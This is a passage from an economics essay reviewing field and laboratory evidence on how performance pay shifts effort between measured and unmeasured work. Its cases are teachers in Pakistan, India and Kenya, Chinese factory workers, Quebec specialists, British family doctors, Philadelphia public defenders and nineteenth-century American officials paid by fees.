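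The evidence of harm is weaker. Neither bonus changed the index of non-test outcomes, compared with the flat raise, by more than chance could explain. Brown and Andrabi describe the fall in love of learning under the test-based bonus as significant, but the p-value for that comparison is 0.12 by the standard method and 0.10 by an alternative one. Their main evidence is that pupils whose teachers earned raises through test scores enjoyed learning less than pupils in the manager-judged schools, and more of them wanted to leave. The two groups showed no detectable difference in ethics, global citizenship or inquisitiveness. Brown and Andrabi adjusted the test results for pupils' earlier scores but made no such adjustment to the survey answers, so some of the gap may have existed before the trial.

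The films show that the test-based bonus led teachers to lecture more, involve pupils less, and shout and punish more. These teachers also spent about five times as long on test preparation as teachers in the control schools, but the difference was small in absolute terms, at about 0.7 minutes of a 20-minute observation compared with 0.14. Overall teaching quality fell by 0.07 points from an average of 4.67.

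### Separating noise from distortion

Brown and Andrabi use Baker's model to explain their results by distortion and by noise, the part of the measure that doesn't depend on the teacher's work. Both schemes had the same spread of raises, but an extra hour of work did less to move a teacher up the ranking when the measure was noisier, which weakened the incentive. Teachers thought the test-based measure was noisier, by about 0.14 SD, since so much besides their own effort affects a pupil's score.

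To measure the effect of noise, the researchers asked teachers how accurately their manager would rate three of their colleagues. Inaccurate ratings make pay noisier only where they determine raises, so the researchers compared the effect of a manager's inaccuracy in those schools with its effect in schools where ratings did not affect pay. They estimate that one SD more noise lowers test scores by about 0.18 SD, and they found no clear effect on non-test outcomes. Their method also implies that this much extra noise cuts teachers' work by 13 hours a week, which is hard to believe when the average was about 40. These estimates are rough because the link between managers' inaccuracy and teachers' sense of noise was weak.

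To test for distortion, Brown and Andrabi used the goals that managers had set for each teacher in December 2017, before anyone knew which scheme a school would get. In a random three-quarters of the manager-judged schools, these goals then decided the raise. Managers in the control and test-based schools had set the same kinds of goals, but with no money attached, so Brown and Andrabi could see what changed when a goal counted for pay. Paying for test targets went with higher scores and lower non-test outcomes, although the fall was significant only at the 10% level. Paying for professional development, such as training and working with colleagues, raised test scores with no visible harm. This is the study's most convincing evidence of distortion, because a general difference between managers who care about tests and managers who don't would also appear in the schools where the goals carried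 no money.

The researchers calculated that, compared with the other bonus, the manager-judged bonus raised test scores by about 0.024 SD because it was less noisy and lowered them by about 0.03 SD because it put less weight on tests. These effects nearly cancel, so the two bonuses raised scores equally. The same two factors explain less than half of the difference in non-test outcomes, where the manager-judged bonus was ahead by 0.043 SD. Lower noise accounts for 0.008 SD of that gap and lower distortion for 0.011 SD.

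When Brown and Andrabi asked managers to rate imaginary teachers from descriptions, the managers put about twice as much weight on pupils' progress in tests as on either classroom management or attendance. They also knew their own teachers fairly well, and observed about twice as many lessons a year as principals in the United States do. But their judgement had faults. The bonus had no effect on test scores under the fifth of managers whom teachers considered least accurate. In a companion study, managers rated men 10% higher than comparable women when the rating affected pay, and no differently when it was only feedback.

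The manager-judged bonus did better than the flat raise on test scores and attendance and no worse on non-test outcomes, which weakens the argument for fixed wages. A school choosing among the three schemes would do best to improve the measure and keep the bonus.

These findings may not generalize far. Pupils in these schools came from well-off families, and a quarter of the teachers were in their first year. Brown's CV still listed the study as a working paper in March 2025 (Brown, 2025). According to *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials on poverty, the changes in classroom behaviour occurred mainly among teachers who had not wanted performance pay when the researchers offered them a choice beforehand. The trial imposed the contract on everyone. A school that let teachers choose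 might see less shouting and might also attract better teachers, since J-PAL reports that the more effective ones tended to move to the schools with bonuses.

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* reports a newer trial in 131 local districts of Punjab province, which compared measured and judged bonuses for government staff who advise farmers. Staff could earn bonuses for digitally recorded activity, bonuses their supervisors allocated, or supervisor-allocated bonuses with light oversight of the supervisors. All three increased contact with farmers. Staff who earned bonuses for recorded activity mainly visited the same farmers more often, which may be useful to those farmers but is also the easiest way to raise a count of visits. Under the bonuses with oversight, supervisors scheduled more training sessions, which reached more people.

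### Bonuses that helped other subjects

In a randomized trial in India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found no sign that bonuses for some subjects harmed the others. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early version of the study they published in 2011, describes how teachers earned bonuses for their pupils' average improvement on tests run by outsiders. The bonuses averaged 3% of annual pay. Pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.19 SD higher in maths and 0.12 SD higher in language than pupils in the control schools. They did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and also in subjects that earned no bonus. The bonus schools also outperformed other randomly chosen schools that received extra resources of similar value.

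In the Indian study, scores also rose in the subjects that carried no bonus. They would have fallen if teachers had taken time from those subjects to drill maths and language. This agrees with the gains that Brown and Andrabi found on questions from outside the curriculum. But the subjects without a bonus were still tested, whereas the critics of test-based pay in 1991 worried about the neglect of qualities that are not tested, such as curiosity. We can't tell from either result whether pupils became more curious.

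A similar bonus in Kenya achieved much less. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomized trial of a programme that rewarded primary school teachers for test scores and penalized them when pupils missed the exam. More of the enrolled pupils sat the exams that determined the rewards, and scores on those exams rose, but scores on other exams did not. Teachers were absent as often and set as much homework as before, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the test. The programme seems to have led to extra coaching that taught pupils little that lasted after the exam, and there is no sign that it harmed ordinary lessons.

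Even the gain in rewarded scores is unreliable. In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022) paid some teachers a bonus in advance and required them to return it if their pupils didn't improve enough. People generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, so this should be a strong incentive. It raised maths scores by 0.124 SD on average over two rounds, but the gain was large in the first round and absent in the second. Ordinary bonuses, paid at the end of the year, had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

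### Cheating

Some teachers raise test scores by cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools by finding classrooms with unexpected score changes and suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They conclude that strong incentives are especially likely to cause trouble when results just above a cutoff are rewarded much more than results just below it. Similarly, the easiest way for Wells Fargo employees to hit their targets was to open fake accounts, which had no value.

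The Pakistani schools could have had the same problem, because teachers often marked their own pupils' papers for one of the two exams that decided the test-based raise. Brown and Andrabi had someone else re-mark a tenth of each teacher's papers, and more if the marks disagreed. They found little manipulation. It was mostly teachers lifting pupils from just below the pass mark to just above it, and it was no more common where test scores affected pay. We can't tell how far the audit discouraged cheating. A school that pays for scores also has to pay for some kind of audit, which a flat raise doesn't require.

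### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

Factory work offers a cleaner test, since inspectors can judge the quality of a finished product more easily than researchers can judge a pupil's love of learning. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) gave factory workers a bonus for the quantity they produced. Managers tracked quantity but not quality, and the researchers hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. The experiment covered 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations, according to the summary quoted in the blog post *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2013).

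The effect depended on whether workers' basic wage was flat or rose with their output. In an earlier version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) report that the bonus led workers on flat pay to produce much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers already on a piece rate produced slightly more, with no change in quality. The slightly more cautious 2018 version describes a trade-off between quality and quantity that is statistically significant only for the workers on flat pay.

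The results for piece-rate workers don't show that strong incentives leave quality unharmed, because the experiment measured only the effect of the extra bonus. These workers already had a reason to hurry, and they may have given up whatever care they could spare long before the experiment began. If speed and care compete as completely as the contractor's two tasks did, the piece rate had already shifted as much effort from care to speed as a larger bonus could. The results fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that speed and care don't conflict. To tell which is right, we would need to compare the quality of the piece-rate workers' output with that of similar workers on flat pay.

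In a 2015 draft, Hong and colleagues note that most earlier studies had not found such clear evidence of workers trading quality for quantity. One possible reason is that workers take a piece rate as a sign of good monitoring, as Al-Ubaydli and his colleagues proposed. Workers may not believe this for long if managers track only quantity.

### Varying the mismatch in a laboratory

Researchers can't choose how badly a measure fits what the employer wants in schools and factories, but Nuño-Ledesma (2025) could in the experiment reported in *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*. He had 88 students play workers who chose how much effort to put into two activities, A and B, while a computer played the employer. Students lost points for effort and were paid a salary plus a rate multiplied by a measure. Half of them had a mild mismatch, in which B added about three times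 as much to quality as A but counted only slightly more in the measure. For the other half, B added about seven times as much to quality as A, but A counted five times as much as B in the measure.

The cosine in Baker's formula is about 0.96 for the mild mismatch and 0.33 for the severe one, so the best rate for the severe mismatch is about a third of the best rate for the mild one. Every student played 16 rounds at the best rate for their own condition and 16 at the best rate for the other.

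The students behaved much as the model predicts. Students with the severe mismatch who received the strong rate put more effort into both activities, and quality rose, but the employer's profit fell because it had to compensate them for a lot of effort on A. When students with the mild mismatch received the weak rate, profit fell by less than the model predicts because they worked harder than their pay justified, even though no human employer benefited. This looks a little like baseline motivation, but the extra output shrank over the rounds, so some of it was probably due to inexperience.

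Nuño-Ledesma argues that this helps explain why weak incentives are so common in practice, since a rate that is too low costs little when the measure is good. But his experiment didn't test effort substitution, because C12 was zero by design.

### What these results imply for equation (7)

A trial that records both the results a bonus measures and those it doesn't gives a rough estimate of C12/C22, the rate in equation (7) at which measured work displaces unmeasured work. In Pakistan, the test-based bonus raised test scores by 0.092 SD and lowered the non-test index by 0.033 SD, a ratio of about 0.36. With that ratio, the best bonus rate would fall to zero if the school system valued an SD of non-test outcomes about 2.8 times as highly as an SD of test scores. If love of learning is the only non-test outcome that matters, the ratio is about 0.96, and a school that valued it as highly as test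 scores would gain almost nothing from the bonus.

These estimates are very imprecise. The p-value for the change in the non-test index is 0.29, which implies a 95% range from a loss of about 0.10 SD to a gain of about 0.03 SD, so the trial can't even establish whether C12 is positive. Pupils' results are also an imperfect guide to teachers' effort. A teacher who shouts to keep the class working may make pupils dislike school without neglecting anything. That harm comes from how she does the measured work, so it lowers B1.

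The Indian result has two possible explanations, and either would raise the best rate. Pupils who read better may also have learned more science, so that effort on reading was worth more than the reading test showed, which raises B1. Or teachers who prepared more carefully for the rewarded subjects may have found the others easier to teach, which makes C12 negative. In Kenya, extra coaching seems to have displaced nothing, so C12 was probably close to zero. The best rate there is low because the coaching was worth little, so B1 was small, and not because teachers neglected the rest of the job.

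The factory is the only one of these cases where C12 is clearly positive, because a minute a production worker spends checking a piece is a minute not spent making the next one. Teaching is more mixed. Much of what raises a test score, such as planning a lesson well or helping a pupil follow the textbook, also improves the work that isn't measured, while practice papers and strict discipline may not. A bonus is more likely to improve unmeasured work when the easiest way to raise the measure is to do the whole job better. When there is an easier way, some people will find it, as teachers in Kenya and Chicago did.

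The bonuses in the teacher trials were also small. They averaged 3% of pay in India, and in Pakistan almost half of the teachers in the bonus schools were in the middle band, which earned the same 5% as the control group. My worked example in the last section assumed that each unit of measured work displaces the same amount of unmeasured work however strong the incentive is. But teachers may respond to a mild incentive by working in their spare time, and take time from their other work only when the bonus is larger. If so, we can learn little about very strong incentives from the modest losses in these trials.

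## What happened when doctors and lawyers were moved between fees, bonuses and salaries?

In 1999, the Canadian province of Quebec let hospital specialists give up part of their fees in return for a daily payment. Those who accepted billed for fewer services and spent more time teaching, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. But the largest study of their patients found a higher risk of returning to hospital within a month and of dying within a year. Evidence on British family doctors and Philadelphia defence lawyers is more favourable to weak incentives, though the Philadelphia lawyers being compared differed in much more than their pay.

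### Quebec's daily rate

*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) describes a reform of how Quebec paid specialists. Most had earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. The government wanted them to do more of both, spend longer with each patient, and have less reason to see patients unnecessarily. It offered a mixed contract that paid C$300 for each 3.5-hour half-day in hospital, plus a reduced fee for each service.

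On average, the reduced fee was 41% of the old one. Some services, including most follow-up visits, no longer earned any fee, and counting those lowers the average to 31%. By that measure, neurosurgeons kept about 53% of their old fees and paediatricians 14%. The daily payment covered time spent on patients, teaching and administration, but not research. Specialists still earned full fees in private clinics and outside weekday working hours.

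The new contract cut the incentive to provide services by more than half, but it was not a fixed wage. It also added a second performance measure, time in hospital, by paying specialists for each half-day there whatever they did with it, as long as the activity was on the list.

A department could switch only if all its specialists voted to. A summary by the Paris School of Economics (2021) stresses that doctors could therefore pick the contract that suited how they liked to practise, so simply comparing those who switched with those who didn't is misleading. Before the reform, the specialists who later switched were already billing 15% less than the others and spending about two more hours a week on teaching and administration.

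Dumont and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how much each specialist's work changed between 1996–99 and 2000, then subtracting the change over the same period among specialists who stayed on full fees. This removes any lasting difference between the doctors who switched and those who didn't. Their sample had 2,120 specialists, 423 of whom switched. The data on services came from the agency that pays doctors. The data on hours came from an annual survey by the profession's governing body, which has no say over pay, so doctors had little reason to exaggerate their hours.

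| Outcome | Effect of switching | Percentage change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of billable services per year | −C$8,300 | −6.15% |
| Hours per week seeing patients | −1.14 | −2.57% |
| Hours per week on teaching and administration | +0.53 | +7.9% |
| Hours per week on research | −0.77 | −14.7% |
| Total hours per week | −1.09 | −2.05% |
| Income per year | +C$17,290 | +8.05% |

The first three rows are consistent with equation (7). Before the reform, specialists gave up an hour's fees for each hour they taught. Afterwards they gave up less, because fees were lower and teaching earned the daily rate, so they taught more. The increase is small and significant only at the 10% level, and nearly all of it was teaching.

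The fall in research is effort substitution in the other direction. Neither contract paid for research, but under the new one an hour of research meant giving up an hour of work that the daily rate would have covered. When the government began paying for one neglected task, doctors did more of it and less research, which was still unpaid.

The last two rows are more awkward for the government. Specialists who switched earned more and worked less, and Dumont and colleagues suggest that a lower daily rate might have been enough to persuade them to switch. IESE, a business school, describes a similar result from a much larger scheme. Public doctors received a bonus for working only in the public system, regardless of results, and those who received it worked less. The scheme cost nearly a billion euros a year. In the model from the second section, a higher salary changes only who gets the surplus,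 because richer workers are assumed to be just as willing to work, which apparently wasn't true of these doctors.

### Time per service

Dumont and colleagues concluded from these figures that specialists who switched spent 3.58% longer on each service. This suggests that they traded quantity for quality, though the result is the study's weakest as well as its most hopeful.

The 3.58% rise in average time per service was calculated by subtracting the fall in hours with patients (2.57%) from the fall in services (6.15%), without timing any consultations. The abstract that Dumont and colleagues published in the *Journal of Health Economics* gives 3.81%, which is what we get by dividing hours by services instead. The difference is trivial, but both figures are indirect measures. Average time per service would rise if doctors listened more carefully, but also if they took longer breaks between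 patients, as Dumont and colleagues concede, or if they dropped the quick services and kept the slow ones without changing how they did either.

The result also depends on the comparison group. When Dumont and colleagues compared the specialists who switched with general practitioners, services and hours both fell by 3.9%, so time per service did not rise. This doesn't refute the main estimate, because general practitioners are a worse comparison. Their working hours were already changing differently before the reform. But it does make time per service weak evidence that patients were better off, and Dumont and colleagues call for data on patients' health.

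### What happened to the patients

The first such data came from a single teaching hospital in Sherbrooke. *Physician payment mechanisms, hospital length of stay and risk of readmission* (Échevin and Fortin, 2014) found that patients in departments that switched stayed 4.2% longer, or about 0.28 days. They were no more likely overall to return to the same department with the same diagnosis, although readmissions rose in vascular surgery and rheumatology. On this evidence, the reform increased the use of hospital beds without helping or harming patients overall.

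The same two economists then worked with a third on data from the whole province and reached a different answer. Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2023), in *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System*, followed 320,441 patients through 143 hospitals between 1996 and 2016. The sample was everyone born in April or October of an odd-numbered year who spent at least a day in hospital during that time. Each patient moves between hospital, home and death, and the model estimates the chance of each move on each day, given that it hasn't happened yet. Statisticians call this chance a hazard. For a patient who has been at home for t days, the hazard of readmission is

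h(t) = h0(t) · exp(θ·M + other factors) · v

Here h0(t) is the ordinary pattern over time, and M is 1 if the patient's department had switched to mixed pay and 0 if it hadn't. The other factors include age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, hospital, specialty and year. The last term, v, represents differences in patients' frailty that the records don't show, and θ is the effect of mixed pay. The model compares patients in departments that switched with patients in departments that never did, before and after the change, roughly as the earlier study compared doctors.

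Mixed pay raised the risk of readmission within 30 days, to the same department with the same diagnosis, by about 19.5% (θ = 0.178). It raised the risk of death at home within a year of leaving hospital by about 6.4% (θ = 0.062). Echevin and colleagues report 17.8% and 6.2% because they use the usual approximation, which treats θ as the percentage change. Mixed pay had no detectable effect on the risk of dying in hospital. Patients also stayed about three-quarters of a day longer, which could mean more careful treatment or more complications.

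These are large relative increases in rare events. About 2% of stays were followed by a readmission of this kind and about 3% by a death at home within the year. If the estimates are right, mixed pay led to about three or four more readmissions and two more deaths for every thousand patients sent home. That is a small added risk for each patient, but a serious harm across a health system that discharges hundreds of thousands of people.

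The harm also grew the longer a department had been on mixed pay, as the next table shows. The table uses the same approximation.

| Time on mixed pay | Readmission within 30 days | Death at home within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 years | +4.7% | −2.5% |
| 2 to 4 years | +24.7% | +2.1% |
| 5 to 9 years | +22.4% | +7.5% |
| 10 years or more | +40.0% | +21.2% |

The two figures for the first two years could be due to chance, as could the 2.1%. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Dumont and colleagues, whose data stop in 2000, when no department had been on mixed pay for much more than a year. The later study also finds no harm that early. Anyone who evaluated the reform after twelve months would have seen more teaching, more time per service and no extra deaths, and could reasonably have called it a success.

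### How far to trust the Quebec result

The main weakness is that departments chose how they were paid. A department whose doctors prefer teaching to treating patients has good reason to vote for the daily rate, and its patients might have done worse under any contract. Doctors on a daily rate also lose less income by taking complicated cases, so they may have ended up with sicker patients.

Echevin and colleagues can't rule this out, because they have nothing that pushed some departments to switch for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. They rely on controls that allow each of the 80 largest hospitals and each of the main specialties its own level of risk. They couldn't give each department its own level, because this would have added thousands of parameters to a model that was already very hard to estimate. If the surgeons at one hospital were worse than both the hospital's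 average and the average for surgeons, and also keener on mixed pay, their worse results would appear in the model as an effect of the contract.

The estimated effect on readmission was 0.222 with controls for only the ten largest hospitals and 0.178 with controls for 80. Finer controls might have reduced it further, but they would have to make a much larger difference to bring it to zero. Leaving out patients' diagnoses and other illnesses hardly changed the readmission result, which is some reassurance that sicker patients don't explain it. Before the reform, readmissions and deaths followed parallel trends in departments that would later switch and those that wouldn't, but that test covers less than four years, and the harm appears mostly five or ten years later.

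The growth of the harm over time may also partly reflect which departments adopted mixed pay first. Only early adopters can have spent ten years on it, and adoption was fastest in paediatrics and psychiatry, two of the specialties where readmissions rose most. The 40% in the last row may therefore not be entirely the effect of a decade of daily pay on a doctor.

The results vary enough by specialty to make me cautious about the average. Readmissions rose clearly in paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, general surgery and internal medicine. They did not rise clearly in cardiology, gastroenterology or urology, and they fell slightly in the group of smaller specialties. In paediatrics, θ was 0.835, so the risk of readmission more than doubled. I find it hard to believe that changing the pay of people who chose to treat sick children had an effect that large, and I suspect that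 something else changed in those departments as well.

The study, first a working paper, has since appeared in *Health Economics*, where Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2025) again conclude that the reform reduced quality, as measured by readmission and by death after discharge. Referees accepted the method, but a vote still determined who came under the reform, so assignment wasn't random.

### Why weaker pay might have hurt

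If the harm is real, the simplest explanation is the one Echevin and colleagues give, that a daily rate has two opposite effects. Doctors who care a lot about patients can now take longer over them, while those who don't, or who find the work a strain, can do the minimum and receive the same C$300. The average effect depends on how many doctors there are of each kind, and so on their baseline motivation.

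The paper adds that not much else in Quebec would have stopped a doctor from putting in less effort. Patients waited a long time to see any specialist, so even a careless one had enough of them. Colleagues can shame a doctor into working harder, but here the whole department had voted for the new contract. Some department heads may have supervised closely, but the contract didn't require it.

A second explanation is that cutting fees may have discouraged useful care, even if doctors weren't lazy. Providing a service is often part of good care, although the theory treats the measured number of services as competing with the unmeasured quality of care. A specialist who sees a patient again a week after an operation bills for one more service and may also catch an infection. The old fees rewarded necessary and unnecessary visits alike, so cutting them would discourage both. Most follow-up visits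 lost their fee under the mixed contract, and patients who miss a follow-up might come back as emergencies. The Quebec studies didn't test this link, but it fits the pattern of harm after discharge and none before it.

Thirdly, the contract got worse. Between 1999 and 2023, the daily rate rose by only 24%, while fees almost doubled. Most departments on mixed pay were by then losing money by having switched. None of them switched back during the study period, which Echevin and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to get a whole department to agree. Doctors who feel stuck with a bad contract may not bring much goodwill to their work. If so, some of the later harm comes from this particular contract, and a salary that kept pace with what doctors could earn elsewhere might do better.

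### Bonuses for British family doctors

Britain moved in the opposite direction in 2004, when it introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Family doctors had received much of their income as a fixed sum for each registered patient. The framework added bonuses, worth up to about a quarter of their income, for meeting a long list of targets such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. These doctors were in much the same position as the Chinese factory workers on flat pay, except that their bonuses were for the parts of quality that a computer could record.

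Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical indicators*, examined what happened to the care that the framework did not reward. They used the records of 148 English practices from 2000 to 2007 to track 42 indicators of good care, 23 of which the framework rewarded. Care had already been improving before the framework began in 2004, so they projected the earlier trend forwards and compared the practices' later performance with it.

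In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded indicators improved faster than the trend. They then levelled off, and by the third year 14 were still above the trend. The unrewarded indicators showed no overall change at first, but by the third year they had fallen significantly below their trend. Doran and colleagues conclude that achieving the gains did small harm to the care that earned no bonus.

This is the multitask problem more or less as the theory describes it, and I find it more convincing than the Pakistani teachers' results because the neglected work is so similar to the rewarded work. The effect is small, though, and the estimate assumes that the unrewarded indicators would have kept improving at the old rate, which gets less plausible with each year. A trend has to flatten eventually, if only because nobody can do better than 100%. The health service also presumably chose the rewarded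 indicators because it cares more about them, so it might think it had made a good trade.

In 2014, the government stopped paying for some of the targets. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their bonus with six that kept it, using records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance on all 12 fell immediately, while the six hardly changed, which suggests that doctors had not been doing the work out of professional duty alone.

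How far they fell depended on what the doctor had to do to earn the credit. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed advice about diet and exercise dropped by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid dropped by 12 points. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, but a doctor has to type in that she gave advice. Part of the 62-point drop must therefore come from doctors who kept giving the advice but stopped recording it, or who had recorded it without giving much advice. In either case, much of what the framework had paid for was record-keeping.

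The 12-point drop is harder to explain away. Some patients who would have had a test under the bonus didn't have one after it ended. We can't tell whether they needed it, or whether the doctors spent the time on something more useful that nobody recorded. Under the theory, they would have spent some of it that way. But as far as the records can show, removing the bonus did not bring back better care, and the doctors' baseline motivation was not enough to keep testing at its earlier rate.

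### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of the research on doctors' pay are less definite than any of these studies. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, Jia and colleagues (2021) found 27 studies of payment methods outside hospitals. They concluded that bonuses and higher fees probably increase the quantity of care, and that bonuses may slightly improve the quality of the care they target. The evidence was too poor for them to say how any change in payment affects patients' health.

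There is even less evidence on specialists. Quinn and colleagues (2020) searched for every study of how payment affects specialists' behaviour and found 11 articles on seven reforms. The form of payment clearly affected how much care patients received, but its effect on anything else was unclear. Echevin and colleagues attribute the shortage of studies to a lack of natural experiments, meaning reforms that change some doctors' pay and not others'. The question still matters in practice, because base pay depends on volume for more than 80% of primary care doctors and 90% of specialists in American health systems, according to HealthExec's *Most physicians still paid based on volume*.

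So the Quebec study gets more weight than a study of one reform in one province should, because few others follow specialists' patients long enough to measure survival.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

The best evidence in favour of salaries comes from Philadelphia, which assigned lawyers almost at random in murder cases where the defendant couldn't afford one. The public defenders' office took one in five of these cases, and the courts gave the rest to private lawyers. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares the results. Since assignment didn't depend on the strength of the case, the two groups of defendants should have been alike in everything but their lawyers.

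The salaried defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same question with the methods of earlier studies, which lacked random assignment, the differences were much smaller. This is a reason to distrust comparisons of people who chose their own contract, as the doctors in Quebec did, though it doesn't show in which direction those comparisons are wrong.

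The private lawyers had no strong incentive to win, or even to work long hours on the case, so this result isn't clear evidence that salaries work better than fees. They received a flat fee for preparing the case and a daily rate for time in court. Preparation mattered most, and neither a private lawyer nor a defender earned anything extra for spending another afternoon looking for a witness.

The difference was that the private lawyer could spend that afternoon on another paying client, while the defender had no other clients to bill. Over a year, a flat fee per case is a piece rate on the number of cases, though it looks like a fixed wage within a single case. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a related point about employees, whom firms often forbid to take outside work. Weak incentives in a job protect its unmeasured parts only if the worker can't easily take work with strong incentives elsewhere.

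The defenders also had more help. Two lawyers worked on each murder case, along with investigators and specialists who looked into the defendant's past for reasons to argue for a lighter sentence. Private lawyers mostly worked alone. Judges and lawyers Anderson and Heaton interviewed mentioned this isolation, fees too low to make preparation worthwhile, and the awkward position of lawyers who relied on judges for their next appointment. People who chose to become defenders may also have been more committed to the work than those who took appointments.

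Because cases were assigned at random, we can be confident that the defenders' office as a whole got better results. We can't tell which part of the office was responsible, since every defender had the salary, the colleagues and the investigators together. To find out, the city would have to give some private lawyers the same team while still paying them the flat fee, or pay some defenders by the case. Raising the flat fee would be the easiest reform and might attract better lawyers, but they would still earn the same for a case whether or not they had prepared it.

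## Why are many professionals on salaries, and what makes them work well?

The Philadelphia defenders had a salary, but they also had colleagues and investigators and took no private clients. Few professionals work for a salary and nothing else. Where salaries work well, the employer usually also restricts outside work, controls promotion and judges how well people do their jobs. Where nobody does this, some salaried teachers and health workers stay at home. Employers pay salaries partly because quality is hard to measure, but risk, custom, politics and the kind of people a job attracts also matter. Some professions have strong incentives even though the quality of their work is very hard to measure.

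### Which professionals earn salaries?

Judges are the clearest case of professionals on salaries. The US Constitution bars Congress from cutting federal judges' salaries while they serve, and judges earn no more for deciding more cases or deciding them well. Most professors and civil servants earn salaries too, although professors who publish a lot can expect promotion and better offers elsewhere. Many lawyers in private practice bill by the hour, which rewards long work whether or not it helps the client. Some American lawyers instead take a share of what the client wins.

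Doctors are somewhere in between. The latest US figures come from a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 5,000 doctors. *Physician compensation methods* (Igwe, 2026) leaves out those who practise alone and divides the others' income by source. Productivity here means the doctor's own output, such as the number and complexity of the services she provides.

| Doctors | Share of income from salary | Share from productivity |
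| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 58% | 28% |
| Employees | 70% | 22% |
| Part-owners of their practice | 35% | 41% |
| Working for a hospital | 75% | 15% |
| Orthopaedic surgeons | 36% | 53% |
| Ophthalmologists | 35% | 57% |

Most of the remainder came from the practice's profits, and only about 4% from bonuses for anything else. Salary's share has risen from 50% in 2014. Even so, only 19% of doctors were paid by salary alone, and 14.5% by productivity pay alone.

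An earlier study, *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems* (Reid, Tom and colleagues, 2022), found much more pay for volume. It drew on pay documents from 31 physician organizations in four states and interviews with their leaders between 2017 and 2019. Volume affected the pay of primary care doctors in 26 of the 31 organizations, and made up 68% of their pay there on average. It affected specialists' pay in 28 of 30 organizations, and made up 74% there. If we count the other organizations as zero, volume made up about 57% of primary care pay and 69% of specialist pay. Incentives for clinical quality averaged less than 5% of pay where they existed, and those for patient satisfaction less than 3%.

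The studies differ partly because they define salary differently. Reid and colleagues asked how each organization set its salaries, and counted a salary as pay for volume if the previous year's volume determined it. A doctor on such a salary is paid more for seeing an extra patient, as she would be with a fee, but a year later. She would probably still tell a survey that she is salaried. The difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because salaried doctors in the Association's survey most often said that their specialty and the time they worked set their salary. The earlier study also covered a small number of organizations, all affiliated with health systems. By either study's count, volume determines a substantial part of what American doctors earn.

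Schools also use performance pay more than the standard example of the salaried teacher suggests. *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay* (Brown and Andrabi, 2020) cites World Bank figures showing that two-thirds of countries offer public school teachers some kind of performance incentive, up from one-third a decade earlier. The sums can be tiny, as in a 1997 study cited in *Sorting with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2006), where 12% of American school districts used merit pay, worth around 2% of base pay.

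### Why American officials stopped earning fees

In the nineteenth century, before salaries became normal for American public officials, prosecutors received a fee for every conviction, tax collectors kept a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered, and clerks earned a fee for each immigrant they made a citizen. *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), by the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo, explains why lawmakers replaced these payments with salaries. The argument, which Parrillo summarizes in *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014), treats fees for services that people wanted separately from bounties for things they resisted.

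Adam Smith thought that courts funded by fees would compete for cases by being quick and impartial, according to a Boston Review article. Fees did make officials helpful to people who wanted their services. Clerks naturalized immigrants much faster and more willingly when they earned a fee for each new citizen than salaried officials did later.

One early objection to fees was that officials had a monopoly. Only the government could grant citizenship or title to public land, so an official who could bargain over his fee could overcharge. Another was that officials who lived on fees could keep the government running without money voted by the people's representatives. Legislatures therefore began to fix each fee by law, but the lists couldn't keep up with the work. In an interview for BackStory's *A Century of Reform*, Parrillo describes land officers who asked permission to charge settlers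 for help with their forms. The settlers wanted to pay, since a private attorney might cost more, but the officers' superiors refused because Congress hadn't listed that fee. Lawmakers eventually gave up on regulating fees and banned them.

The other objection was that officials served the people who paid them at the expense of everyone else. Land officers interpreted the law in favour of settlers, and clerks interpreted it in favour of immigrants. This lasted until other groups were organized enough to complain. Around 1900, conservationists campaigned for land officers who could refuse settlers, and opponents of immigration wanted clerks who could refuse immigrants. Ariens (2014) adds in a review of the book, *Against the Profit Motive*, that lawmakers changed their minds once they saw land as limited, so that granting a plot to one person meant another could not have it.

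Bounties began as a remedy for weak incentives. Before the middle of the century, most law enforcers were neighbours who worked part-time for little or no money. They were willing to act against the occasional offender, but not to impose unpopular taxes or a ban on alcohol on their own town. Legislatures then offered money. Parrillo gave BackStory the example of a prosecutor who might get $10 for a misdemeanour, $20 for an ordinary felony, and $50 or $100 for a conviction under the gambling or prohibition laws. The money was supposed to prevent corruption by giving him a reason to enforce a law his neighbours hated.

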